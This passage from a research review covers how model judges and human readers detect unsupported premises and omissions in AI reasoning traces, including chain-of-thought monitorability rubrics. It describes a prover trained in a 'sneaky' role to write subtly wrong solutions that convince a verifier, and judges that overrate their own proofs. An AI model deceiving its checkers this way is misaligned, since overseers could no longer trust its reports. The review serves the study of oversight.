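The Hard2Verify solutions average about nine steps. The same jury scored 61.5 on DeltaBench, which contains longer traces from mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8. The two benchmarks differ in more than length, but high scores on short solutions do not carry over to every kind of trace.

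Neither benchmark reports separate results for unsupported premises and overgeneralisations. When Wang and colleagues ran a jury on 1,920 traces by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, the most common problems it found under "proof methodology and rigor" were incomplete checks of cases and unproven assumptions treated as facts. This suggests that juries flag both faults, but nobody compared these findings with human labels.

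### Shared blind spots

Combining judges cannot catch an error that all of them miss. This is a particular concern when a model grades its own work or that of a similar model, because whatever led to a false premise in the trace may also lead the judge to accept it.

The evidence that models favour their own proofs is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made their largest average errors when grading their own proofs. Gemini marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high, DeepSeek-R1's 0.45 points too high, and o3's slightly too low. But o3 marked its own proofs too low, and DeepSeek-R1 marked Gemini's proofs too high by almost as much as its own. Gemini's proofs may have received high marks because they looked more correct than they were.

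A judge may also miss an error because it does not know how to solve the problem. On problems where o3's own proofs scored two points or less, it marked proofs an average of 1.4 points too high when it had no reference solution or marking scheme. These problems probably had many bad proofs, which o3 tended to overrate anyway, so its inability to solve the problems may explain only part of the overmarking.

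In the jury results, three runs of the same model found far more errors than one run, so a model can catch many of the errors it misses in a single run. The results do not show how many of the remaining errors the model would miss every time. The juries of five different open models scored no higher than three runs of GPT-OSS-120B, so mixing models did not clearly help. None of these studies directly tested whether the errors a model makes when solving problems are the same ones it misses as a judge.

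The judges in these studies date from 2024 to mid-2026, and current models may miss fewer errors. Greater ability would not fully solve the problem in everyday use, where most questions have no reference solution or formal verifier and a judge can rely only on its own sense of what is plausible.

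## How well people notice the errors

People who check a model's reasoning, like model judges, can mistakenly accept a step because it sounds plausible. Few experiments have measured how often this happens. The largest relevant one is about moral judgements, where readers cannot simply work out the right answer.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 people online and showed each of them a single explanation. It concerned a photograph and a short description of a social situation, and it ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the explanations, and GPT-5.2 and two people checked that they contained no errors. The researchers left some of them clean and altered the others in one of three ways:

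- Omission: they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- Invention: they added a plausible detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description.

An invention in this sense is an unsupported premise. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Half of the explanations ended with the verdict the source benchmark marks as correct, and half with the opposite one. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of participants who reported an error.

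| Explanation | All | Benchmark's verdict | Opposite verdict | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 48 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3 | 51 | 78 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some participants reported errors in clean explanations, so the rates for flawed explanations overstate how many people found the actual fault. Compared with clean explanations, omissions raised the share of error reports by 24 percentage points, contradictions by 54 and inventions by 51.

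The verdict also affected how often participants reported errors. When a clean explanation reached the opposite verdict, 27% of participants reported an error. Park and colleagues suggest that some of them treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of bad reasoning. Others may have been right, since an argument for a wrong moral conclusion probably has a weak step somewhere, even if it contains none of the three types of error.

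People who missed the fault in an altered explanation gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, much as if it had contained no fault. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. This does not prove that noticing an error reduces trust, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for one.

In 27.5% of the responses to omissions, participants missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. The rates for contradictions and inventions were about half as high. The study's appendix gives higher rates for omissions (42% with the benchmark's verdict and 35% with the opposite one), so the exact figure is uncertain. Omissions had the highest rate in both sets of results.

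### Whether a missing premise is an error

Park and colleagues suggest that readers treat the explanations with omissions as enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. A reader who thinks the missing step was too obvious to mention will fill it in without asking whether it is justified. The model judges in *LogicGraph* seemed to do the same.

Readers who fill in a missing premise are sometimes right to do so. Suppose a photograph shows a car with no permit in a parking space reserved for disabled drivers. A complete explanation might say that the space is reserved, that the car has no permit, and that parking there is therefore wrong. Removing the statement about the permit leaves a logical gap, but anyone looking at the photograph can fill it correctly.

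The premises omitted in the study were normally true, and participants could often see that they were, because each missing sentence came from an explanation that the checkers had accepted as grounded in the photograph and the description. A participant who did not report an error may therefore still have understood the argument. The experiment did not test conclusions that depended on a false or unsupported unstated premise, which is when supplying the missing premise does harm. The study acknowledges that some omissions may have seemed too obvious to mention, but it still counts them as missed errors.

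The wording of the question may also have lowered the detection rate, because many people would not call a missing step "a factual or logical error". Results from models support this: a model judge given this general question detected 31% of omissions, compared with 79% when the instructions defined the three types of error. The false alarm rate on clean explanations was 20% in both cases. Telling the judge to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Better instructions might help people too, but the study did not test this.

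Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also detected omissions least often of the three types, catching 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. When the researchers repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the judge identified the contradictions every time but the omissions in only 28.4% of attempts. It never found more than half of the omissions in any of its five attempts.

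Park and colleagues argue that omissions are especially worrying because they are also the most common error in practice. They had the six models explain 200 scenarios without alteration, and report that omissions accounted for roughly 56–68% of the explanations. This is hard to reconcile with a separate check in which only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations contained any error. The 56–68% is more likely the share of errors that were omissions.

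Even the 23% may be too high. The researchers labelled these explanations using the same instructions that had produced false alarms on 20% of the clean explanations, so many of the errors they counted may not have been real. However, two people agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample. Omissions may well be the most common type of error, but the study does not establish how common they are.

### The effect of a confident tone

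The same experiment varied how certain the explanations sounded by changing only a few words. The hedged version used "might" or "perhaps", the neutral version used "likely", and the confident version used "definitely" or "it is evident that". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly differed between versions.

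These percentages average about 46%, while the three altered types average 58%, so the percentages appear to include clean explanations. A confident tone could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as detection of real errors. But the drop was largest for omissions, so the tone probably made some real errors harder to notice.

The effect matters because models often sound certain. In the researchers' samples, about 35–50% of explanations contained words that strengthened a claim, and 24–48% contained words that weakened one. In the login example, "clearly, all the servers share one database" gives a reader no more evidence than "perhaps they share one", but may make the reader less likely to ask for any.

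### Preferred and effective formats

How the reasoning is laid out can also affect whether people find an error. Lim and colleagues compared six formats on arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions with supporting documents. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats. Some versions were correct and others contained one inserted mistake. Participants chose the faulty step, or answered "no error" or "I cannot determine".

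For each format, the table shows how many of the 50 participants voted it the most helpful overall, how often participants located the mistake, and how often they reported an error in a correct version.

| Format | Votes | Located the mistake | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
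| Several attempts and a majority answer | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan first, then solution | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The remaining five participants saw no difference. The plan-first format therefore received the most votes, although people were much better at locating mistakes in plain step-by-step solutions.

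The advantage in location is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few responses. But the percentages leave out people who missed the error or could not say where it was. With those people included, participants located 21 of 24 errors in the plain format and 12 of 24 in the plan-first format. The difference in false alarms is only three responses and could easily be due to chance.

Noticing that something was wrong was much easier than locating the error. In every format, participants noticed a problem in 92–96% of the faulty versions, far more often than in the moral study. One reason may be that they could compare a faulty version with correct versions of the same problem, which someone reading a single answer cannot do.

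Participants who located a mistake identified its type correctly in only 43 of 109 cases, and in none of the 12 that involved a plan-first solution. Participants also disagreed about which step mattered most to an answer. The study does not establish why a plan made mistakes harder to locate. One possible reason is that a plan and its execution describe the same operation, so a reader may blame the wrong one. The inserted mistakes may also have been in less obvious places in some formats.

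The mismatch between preference and performance is less clear than the overall vote suggests. Plan-first won by only two votes, and when asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 participants chose plain step-by-step and only 6 chose plan-first. Plan-first led 16 to 4 when they were asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning. Many seem to have recognised that the plain format exposed errors but felt more confident with a plan.

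The short solutions (about four steps) and the choice of problems and participants limit how far the results apply. The study used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, which excluded about four-fifths of the candidate problems. The participants were students recruited through announcements in the principal investigator's courses.

The inserted mistakes were also easier to check than a typical unsupported premise. They were either wrong calculations or "incorrect premises", which the study defines as facts or assumptions that contradict the problem or an earlier step. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but the claim about a shared database in the login example doesn't contradict anything in the log. Participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as the type of error, but this was never the right answer because the researchers had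 not deleted any steps.

### A tool for diagnosing traces

*When the Chain Breaks* deals with traces that can run to a hundred steps or more. Before designing their tool, ReasonDiag, the researchers asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find and explain the errors in an example trace. Some users began with the model's plan, and others with key assumptions or passages where the model repeated itself. They struggled with the length of the trace, and with corrections and changes of direction that made it hard to connect a conclusion to its premises. They checked facts using web searches and their own knowledge.

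ReasonDiag automates part of this work. A language model splits the trace into sentences, sets aside those that make no checkable claim, and identifies the premises of the rest with PARC's linking method. A fact-checking program then searches the web for evidence for or against each claim. A language model also translates each claim and its premises into formal logic so that the Z3 solver can test the inference.

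In one example, a model has to calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then calculates 2025 − 1992. Fact-checking can catch the wrong date. The subtraction would pass the logic check because it follows from that date, but the tool can mark it as affected by the earlier error.

ReasonDiag flags a factual claim when the sources it finds conflict or when it finds none, and its logic check fails any step that relies on an unstated assumption. It should therefore flag the shared database in the login example, but it would also flag many harmless omissions. VeriCoT instead looks for a premise that could fill such a gap.

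In ReasonDiag's technical evaluation, annotators labelled 1,171 checkable sentences in 13 traces, including errors that the model later corrected. The table compares ReasonDiag with GPT-5 given a simple prompt to judge whether each sentence was wrong. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty sentences that the method flagged. All figures are averages over the traces.

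| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

About seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags were therefore false alarms. The researchers accept this because they think dismissing a false alarm is easier than searching a whole trace for an error the tool missed. That is reasonable if readers check the flags carefully, but frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore the flags. The difference in recall is also uncertain because there were only 13 traces. ReasonDiag had higher recall on seven, the simple prompt had higher recall on three, and they tied on three.

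Many of the false alarms came from a few mistakes that spread along the links between steps. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (numbers such as 1 + 2 + 3). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 21 − 6. The fact-checker rejected the statement because it mistook a related but different claim for a refutation, and this led to a run of 18 flagged steps. A reader of this trace has to recognise that the general claim is sound despite the warning.

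The researchers then had 16 people from a local university use ReasonDiag on two traces. On a scale from 1 to 7, the participants gave it an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The display of how errors spread scored lower, at 5.44, and some participants could not follow the lines when many steps were connected. One said that finding the root cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

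Participants also wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence. That would help a reader decide whether to look for support or correct the claim.

The interviews included no comparison group working from the plain text, so they do not establish that people find more errors with ReasonDiag. The ratings are opinions, and in the study of six formats, people were best at locating mistakes in a format other than the most popular one.

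One interview case shows why it can be useful to trace a claim back to its origin. DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many times a New York Yankees player had batted in 1977. It first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figures as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. A participant noticed the change by following the links back from the answer. Someone who read only the later steps would have missed the earlier doubt, which might have prompted them to check the figures.

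### Evidence on overgeneralisation

All three studies cover unsupported premises to some extent. The inventions in the moral study are the closest match, while the incorrect premises in the format study were easier to detect because they contradicted something on the page. None tests overgeneralisation separately, and no other study appears to test how well people notice it in reasoning traces.

The closest evidence comes from research on ordinary arguments. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Participants rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas (arguments that wrongly allow only two options) as more logical than several of the other fallacies, and they were less confident in their judgements of hasty generalisations. This suggests that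 overgeneralisations are relatively hard to recognise, but each person saw only two, and these may have been milder than the other examples.

The models in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were instead most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A person and a model might therefore each catch some errors that the other misses, although a model that recognises a hasty generalisation in a news comment may still miss one in a technical trace.

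Nahar and colleagues also varied the author label shown with the comments. On a scale from 1 to 5, fallacious comments received an average rating of 3.35 when labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI and 2.40 with no label. People who know that a model wrote a trace may therefore be less lenient than readers of human arguments.

Emotional wording can also make fallacies harder to identify. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the fallacies, including faulty generalisations, in 1,000 short arguments. Language models had rewritten 800 of them to sound more emotional. People's F1 score for identifying the type of fallacy was about 14.5% lower for the rewritten arguments than for the originals. The largest drops were mostly in cases where models had inserted emotionally loaded words into the argument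 itself.

Participants in that study found arguments they had labelled as faulty generalisations less convincing than those they had labelled as any of the other four fallacies. This is compatible with the more lenient ratings of news comments, because the result covers only people who believed they had recognised an overgeneralisation. It does not show how many others failed to recognise one.

Overgeneralisations in traces may be about as hard to notice as omissions, because in both cases something is missing from the trace. In the login example, a reader has to think of the servers and pages that are not in the log. Researchers could test this with the moral study's method, by widening the conclusion of a sound explanation and counting how many readers object.

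## How the length of a trace affects checking

A longer trace can be easier to check if it states premises that a shorter one leaves out, because the reader can then examine them. Repetition and comment make checking harder, since the reader has to search more text for the same claims. Each added step could also contain a mistake.

### Terse, complete and padded versions

Here are three ways to write the login example. All of them start from the same log and reach the same conclusion.

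| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Terse | The log shows an error on one server's login page, so the whole service is down. |
| Complete | The log shows an error on one server's login page. A failed database caused the error. All the servers share that database. No page works without it. So the whole service is down. |
| Padded | Let's look carefully at what the log contains. Logs record events as they happen, so they are a good place to start. This one shows an error, and the error is on one server's login page. Login pages matter because customers use them to reach their accounts. All the servers share one database, as is usual for a service like this. Having gone through the log, we can now put these points together. An error on a login page is a serious problem. So the whole service is down. |

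The terse version has a logical gap between the error and the outage. A reader who notices the gap still has to work out what might fill it. The complete version fills the gap, so its conclusion follows if the four sentences before it are true. The log supports only the first of those four, so the complete version is no sounder than the terse one. But it is much easier to check, because an engineer can see which three claims need evidence.

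The padded version is nearly three times as long as the complete one but states fewer of the premises, leaving out what caused the error and whether every page needs the database. The claim about a shared database is in the middle of eight sentences, followed by "as is usual for a service like this", which sounds like a reason but is not evidence about this service.

In their moral study, Park and colleagues found that people reported invented details more often than missing sentences, which somewhat supports the idea that stating premises helps. The comparison is imperfect because the missing sentences were mostly true, whereas the invented details had no support.

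No trace can state everything, however, and whether a sentence completes an argument or pads it depends partly on what the reader already knows.

### More steps, more places for error

As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose each step has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that all n steps are supported is then 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unsupported step is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

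| Steps in the trace | Chance of at least one fault | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 |

This calculation simplifies real traces. The number of steps depends on how someone divides the text. Splitting each of ten steps into two adds no new claims, so the risk per step should fall by about half, and twenty steps with a 2.5% risk each give about the same 40% as before. Steps also differ in risk. A long trace may contain many steps that restate the question or repeat a calculation, and few that introduce a new fact.

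Faults also tend to occur together, since a model that accepts a false premise may use it in later steps. For a given error rate per step, fewer traces contain a fault than the formula predicts if faults cluster this way. In the extreme case, with an error rate of 5% per step, 5% of traces would be faulty at every step and the rest would have no faults, however long the traces were.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found evidence that a bad idea can affect later steps in a trace even after the model has given up on it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert traces into graphs and mark the abandoned attempts. Removing these attempts from traces with wrong answers substantially raised accuracy.

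A model may also correct a fault, leaving an error in the trace that the conclusion does not depend on. It can also reach the right answer and then reason towards a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured this in five models that reason about images by cutting traces at every line break and forcing the model to answer from each partial trace. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with pictures, the models reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one on 6.6% to 14.2% of questions. The causes were mostly faulty logic and misreadings of the picture, with few mistakes in calculation.

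Luck probably accounts for part of those rates, because a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes reach the right one by chance, especially on multiple-choice questions. But luck cannot explain them fully, because the problem was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Methods that shorten traces by stopping the reasoning early removed many redundant steps but did not reduce this kind of failure.

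### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric from Google DeepMind that scores a trace's legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. A trace is legible if a reader can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the reader needs to reach the same answer.

A language model applies the rubric, using instructions that include worked examples. The examples below all have the same question, written in English, about the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and the same final answer, 5.

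| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| A complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 3 |
| A dreamlike story in which clouds take the shapes of the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| The full derivation, then a switch to "Newton's law of triangles", which gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

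The German trace gets zero for legibility because the rubric assumes that the person who asked the question is checking the trace without a translation tool.

The last example is the most important for checking because the trace receives full marks despite containing an unsupported premise (there is no Newton's law of triangles). The rubric ignores wrong turns as long as the reasoning for the correct answer is present and readable. A high score means a reader can find and follow the reasoning, which may still be unsound. If the service was down, the complete version of the login example would score 4 on both scales, although the log supports only one of its premises.

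The rubric also has no direct penalty for length. The padded version would lose marks for the premises it omits, but not for its filler unless that made the reasoning hard to follow.

To test the scoring, Emmons and colleagues took a good solution to a chemistry problem and made it steadily worse, either by replacing explanations with flowery and then meaningless language or by deleting more and more of the derivation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the scores they expected, but they had revised its instructions using these same cases.

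They then altered a larger set of traces automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language cut legibility to 50% of the maximum or less. Deleting paragraphs, or just one important step, lowered coverage but often left legibility high. Each score therefore responded to the kind of damage it was meant to detect. The study did not check the scores against how well people understood ordinary traces.

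The table shows the average scores of five models on hard questions from science, mathematics and visual puzzles, as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Qwen3's average coverage score is 0.19 points below the maximum of 4. Since a trace can only lose whole points, at most about 19% of Qwen3's traces lost any for coverage. The same calculation gives a limit of about 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, although Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%.

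Some lapses in coverage involved premises that a reader could not check. The judge noted that Qwen3's traces sometimes seemed to include an unacknowledged guess at a crucial step, or presented intermediate results as recalled from textbooks. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave an answer that did not appear anywhere in its trace.

These high scores come only from traces that led to correct answers. Emmons and colleagues excluded the rest so that the scores would not depend on how capable a model was, but readers most need to find faults in the excluded traces. They also point out that the judge's ability determines which steps count as too obvious to state. A strong judge may fill a gap that would stop an ordinary user, as the judges in *LogicGraph* did when they filled in a missing rule.

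### Training models to write checkable solutions

Checkability is how reliably and easily a reader can tell sound reasoning from unsound. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train for it directly, using models from the GPT-4 family and school-level word problems. They call the property "legibility", but they mean that a reader would spot any errors, which is closer to checkability.

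In their method, a large model called the prover writes solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prover's instructions give it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the deceptive or "sneaky" role, it should write incorrect ones that convince it. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
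2. The prover learns by reinforcement to convince this verifier in both roles.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state.

The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the prover's answer suits its role and −V′ when it does not. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A helpful prover therefore gains from convincing right answers and loses more from wrong answers as they become more convincing.

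Ideally, the helpful prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept all of them and reject every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write. Neural networks can only approximate this. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if it relies on an unsupported premise.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The researchers then gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. People could reliably judge the solutions the prover wrote before this training. They were slower and less accurate with the later ones, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve.

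With the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the study calls the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

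The deceptive prover's mistakes became more subtle. One of its early solutions, about a lemonade stand, rambles about the seller's motives and relatives. A later one, about two flatmates buying paint, is orderly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it has them buy four gallons at $50 a gallon and pay $100 each, when they need only three gallons and should pay $75 each.

The study also reports that people found the deceptive solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

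The verifier's size also mattered. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. One solution began with repeated offers to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts" before getting to a sum about people's ages. This suggests that training against a weak verifier can encourage padding.

These results do not establish that length itself makes a solution harder to check. In the model trained only for correctness, the length, organisation and wording of the solutions changed together. A 45-second limit would also penalise a long solution even if it was clear.

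Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write the explanation. Kim and Lee tried this with two much smaller models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 1.5B. A solver works on the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained by a method like the original one was correct 22.3% of the time, but it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

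The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. A translation could also hide a fault in the solver's trace. If the solver relied on an unsupported premise, the translator might write a sound argument for the same answer, as GPT-6 Astra did when it turned a faulty proof into a correct one in Lean. A reader would then have good reason to accept the answer without knowing about the fault.

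### Length and correct answers

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer traces usually let a monitor infer more about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint. It is one of several studies of trace length that don't measure whether readers find errors.

Other researchers measure whether longer traces lead to correct answers more often. Comparing traces from different questions is misleading, because harder questions tend to produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Feng and colleagues therefore collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models and compared traces for the same question. For most models, shorter traces were more accurate. Traces in which rechecking took up a smaller share were also usually more accurate, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics.

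The share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts predicted mistakes more consistently than length did. Feng and colleagues used this share to choose among 64 traces for each problem, which improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition by up to 10%. Choosing the shortest trace helped less. Length may therefore have been mainly a sign of failed attempts.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, June 2026) supports this interpretation. Wang and Reid sampled many traces for each question from 25 models, then paired shorter traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long in which the same model followed the same plan. Another model judged whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judgement as a check. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

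| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

The advantage of shorter traces almost disappeared in the other reasoning models when the traces compared had the same plan. Where longer traces did better, the model was more likely to have used the extra text to verify a step or test an answer. Restating or elaborating on a point made no difference. The apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues' result on rechecking may arise because models recheck more when an attempt is going badly. Comparing traces with the same plan removes much of that effect.

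Wang and Reid also gave models short written traces padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning, so that they were as long as a fuller version. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with the short traces alone, while fuller reasoning of similar length raised accuracy by 2 to 25 percentage points. So the content of the extra text matters more than the amount for the model that continues from a trace, too.

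None of these results measures how well people detect errors. A monitor may correctly infer that a model used a hint without determining whether the model's argument is sound. A trace can also lead to the right answer but be almost impossible to check, like the unintelligible solutions in the prover experiment.

### Length and error detection by readers

To test directly whether length affects checking, researchers could write the same faulty argument at several lengths and count how many readers find the fault in each version. No published study appears to have done this with reasoning traces, but two experiments come fairly close.

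In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations for the same questions. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Some answers came with a long explanation, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others came with a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words, or only a sentence on how sure the model was. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

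Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant would give a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. The average was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence. The statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

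Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to answer the questions themselves, so they could not easily have used the extra detail, though an expert might have found mistakes in it. Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to judge answers rather than individual steps. The longer explanations contained more reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a more complete explanation from the effect of padding.

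Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge the reasoning as well as the answer in GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each response contained an analysis and a conclusion, and the researchers had planted an error in seven of the conclusions. They divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals for the wrong responses.

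| Length | Wrong response rejected | Interval | Correct response accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5 | 12.7–42.2 | 71.5 |
| Medium | 54.2 | 36.2–71.3 | 81.1 |
| Long | 30.7 | 16.9–49.1 | 79.5 |

Friedman and colleagues describe medium length as a possible "sweet spot", but their study had only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three per length. Each question also appeared at only one length, so the medium group may have contained the errors that were easiest to notice. The intervals for the three lengths overlap.

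The planted errors also differed from unsupported premises. The researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could find the error by comparing the two. One participant said the breakdown seemed fine until "a switch at the end". Even the longest response was far shorter than a typical trace from a reasoning model.

Summaries shorten a trace, and people find them easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance? (2025)*, participants gave better ratings to summaries and explanations of DeepSeek-R1's traces than to the raw traces, which fits the complaints about length from ReasonDiag's interviewees. But the comparison of six formats showed that readers did not always find the most errors in the format they preferred.

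A summary may also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge answers they could not verify directly. Reasoning traces, summaries of traces and explanations written after the answer could all make people worse at detecting wrong answers. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer produced the least false trust, and people who saw them still detected errors accurately.

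## Whether faulty steps change the answer, and attempts to correct them

When a trace contains a false step and ends in a wrong answer, the step is sometimes the cause. Heyman and Zylberberg found good evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers in graph colouring. But a model may also abandon a false step, repeat it elsewhere in the trace, or get its answer some other way. In those cases, correcting the step may improve the text without changing the answer.

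### Which errors feed into an answer

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into graphs to find out which steps an answer depends on. It splits a trace into pieces no longer than a sentence, gives each piece a role, such as a plan, an inference, an assumption or a comment on earlier work, and links it to the earlier pieces it depends on. PARC does something similar with a single kind of link, while *ReasoningFlow* has 14, including links for corrections and changes of plan.

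Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand to test the scheme. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces from five models and judged whether each inference was correct. The error analysis covers the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

An error is unused if no chain of links connects it to any answer in the trace, including provisional ones. Suppose the model in the login example writes that all the servers share one database, then writes that the log doesn't mention databases and starts again from the error message. The claim is still in the trace, but the answer doesn't depend on it. If a chain connects the error to an answer, that answer may be right or wrong.

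| Questions | Model | Errors | Unused (%) | Fed a right answer (%) | Fed a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 63.9 | 3.3 | 32.8 |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 62.7 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA | QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
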